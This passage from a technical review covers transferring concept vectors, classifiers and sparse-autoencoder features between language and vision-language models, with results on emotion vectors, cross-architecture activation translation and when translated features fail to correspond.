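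A single set of classifiers for nine properties also worked across models. On the ranking measure used for the skin lesions, they averaged 0.966 on the four original models and, with no adjustment, 0.959 on OLMo. Classifiers trained separately for each of the original models averaged 0.963. Some of the nine properties were too easy to detect, because the examples with and without the property came from different collections. For toxicity, the positive examples were online comments and the negative ones were news articles, so a classifier could succeed by recognising news. For emotion, where all the examples came from one collection, the score on OLMo was 0.863, and for social bias it was 0.853, lower than on any of the four original models.

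Another of their tests shows how a good average can hide the loss of one concept. They translated activations into those of Qwen 2.5 7B, for which other researchers had built a tool that describes activations in words. A text classifier then used the descriptions to identify which of the nine properties the original text belonged to. It was right for 95.3% of Qwen's own activations and 84.9% of OLMo's. Nearly all of the drop came from sentiment, where it recognised 100% of Qwen's cases and only 6% of OLMo's. The shared classifiers detected sentiment in OLMo's activations without trouble, so the concept had reached the shared space and was lost somewhere between that space and the descriptions.

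The choice of models limits all of these results. Before building the space, Kim, Mun and Han tested nine candidates by fitting a linear map to Llama 3.2 3B and checking whether it could pick out the right text among 4,096. Four models succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. The researchers dropped the other five, including a Gemma 3 and a Mistral model, which succeeded between 0.1% and 4.7% of the time. OLMo was new to the shared space, but it had already passed this test. The same check is worth running first on any new model, since on this evidence the result is usually clear and about half of models fail.

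### Emotions across sources, modalities and architectures

Most of these experiments change one thing at a time, which makes it hard to tell which change reduces transfer the most. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of change using the same six concepts (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise). It uses three models that read both text and images, and seven sets of examples: three of stories written by language models, two of photographs of faces, and two of synthetic portraits and scenes. For each model and set, an emotion's vector is the average activation for that emotion minus the average over all six, with common background directions removed.

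Changing the examples altered the concepts more than changing the model did. The pattern of which emotions lie close together had a median similarity of 0.95 between two models given the same examples, but only 0.66 within the same model given different examples. One of the two photograph collections, RAF-DB, accounted for much of the difference, because its vectors put disgust nearer to happiness and fear nearer to anger. Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise found that, for scene photographs, a concept's vector depended heavily on the collection its examples came from.

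Emotion vectors derived from text and from images looked almost unrelated. Within one model, the anger vector from stories and the one from faces had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Xing and colleagues then fitted a rotation to five of the six emotions and used it to translate the sixth. The similarity rose to between 0.29 and 0.53 for three of the four image sets, above what shuffled labels would give. For the fourth, RAF-DB, it was only 0.08 to 0.21, and five of the nine comparisons could have been due to chance.

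Despite the low similarities, Xing and colleagues found that emotion vectors from the stories affected a model's reading of faces about as much as vectors from photographs. Adding either kind to the model's activations while it processed a face shifted its reading towards the corresponding emotion, whereas random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Two directions can therefore have similar effects while pointing mostly different ways, so the angle between them is as unreliable a test here as it was for concept detectors.

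Vectors moved between models had no effect until they were translated, after which the effect was strong. The table shows results for vectors learned from face photographs in Ministral 3 and added to Qwen3-VL. The last column gives the increase in the log probability that Qwen3-VL assigns to the intended emotion.

| Map from Ministral 3 to Qwen3-VL | Average similarity to Qwen3-VL's own vectors | Effect on the intended emotion |
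|---|---|---|
| None | About 0 | Essentially none |
| Rotation fitted on 3,000 everyday photographs | 0.47 | 3.33 |
| Rotation fitted on 3,000 neutral faces | 0.70 | 4.11 |
| Not needed (Qwen3-VL's own vectors) | 1 | 4.96 |

Neither set of shared photographs had emotion labels. The neutral faces presumably worked better because they vary in the parts of a face that expressions also change, so they provided data for the map from the relevant region of each model's space. This suggests that an engineer moving the concept "striped" between two models would benefit from including many fabrics in the shared inputs, even unlabelled ones.

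Xing and colleagues also averaged the aligned vectors over all three models and all seven sets. The averages worked in two sizes of Gemma 3, which were not among those three models. Six basic emotions are a favourable case, though, because they are familiar, sharply different from one another and common in any large body of text, unlike a sign such as an "atypical pigment network" in a skin lesion.

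### When features do not correspond

Translation fails between some pairs of models even when their activations look alike. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained small non-linear networks to translate whole activation states rather than single concepts. For three pairs drawn from Qwen2 0.5B, Phi-3 mini and Mistral 7B, the translated state identified the right question among 20 between 45% and 50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. For a fourth pair, whose target was FLAN-T5, a model with a different design, the result was exactly 5%.

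The next test inserted the translated state into the target model and let it write 25 tokens (word fragments). From Qwen2 to Phi-3, the text matched the right question in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), compared with none when the inserted state came from a wrong question. The 30 trials covered only ten questions, three times each. With Mistral as the target, the rate was zero for both source models, although translation into Mistral had looked just as good in the first test. The failures may also reflect how the state was inserted, but they are still a reason not to judge a translation by retrieval alone.

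A further difficulty with dictionaries is that an autoencoder's features depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one large dictionary for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features reappeared. So if an engineer trains a dictionary on a new model and finds no counterpart for "striped", the model may still represent stripes, because the new dictionary may have divided up the activations differently.

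Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, explain how translation can succeed while the concepts fail to match. Let $\psi_A$ turn model A's activations $x_A$ into features, let $\psi_B$ do the same for model B, and let $\psi_B^{-1}$ be the decoder that rebuilds B's activations from features. Good translation and consistent concepts are then two separate requirements:

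$$\psi_B^{-1}(\psi_A(x_A)) \approx x_B \qquad\qquad \psi_A(x_A) \approx \psi_B(x_B)$$

The first requires A's features to reconstruct B's activations, and the second requires both models to activate the same features. The two are equivalent if each dictionary reconstructs its own model's activations perfectly and no two sets of features give the same reconstruction. Sparse autoencoders have more features than activation dimensions, so different sets of features can give the same reconstruction.

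Translation between two models can be perfect even when they have no active feature in common. Suppose a shared dictionary has three features for two activations, with "striped" as (1, 0), "blue" as (0, 1) and "deckchair" as (1, 1). A photograph of a blue striped deckchair has activations (1, 1) in both models. The first model's encoder activates "striped" and "blue", while the second's activates only "deckchair". Both encodings reconstruct (1, 1) exactly, but counting striped items with the second model's features would miss this one.

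Keeping few features active rules out some of these ambiguities, but Dhimoila and colleagues found that it did not remove the problem in practice. Training for good translation did not reliably produce matching concepts, or vice versa.

They checked their measure of matching against people's judgement. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated one feature, then chose which of two other sets belonged to its partner. The odds of choosing correctly were 1.5 times as high for pairs that scored well on the measure as for pairs that scored badly, and 2.75 times as high as for features trained with no alignment. When Dhimoila and colleagues trained for both requirements together, the result did as well as or better than specialised methods on those methods' own measures. Without any shared inputs, it could not match individual examples on real data, but pairing as little as 1% of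 the data restored the match.
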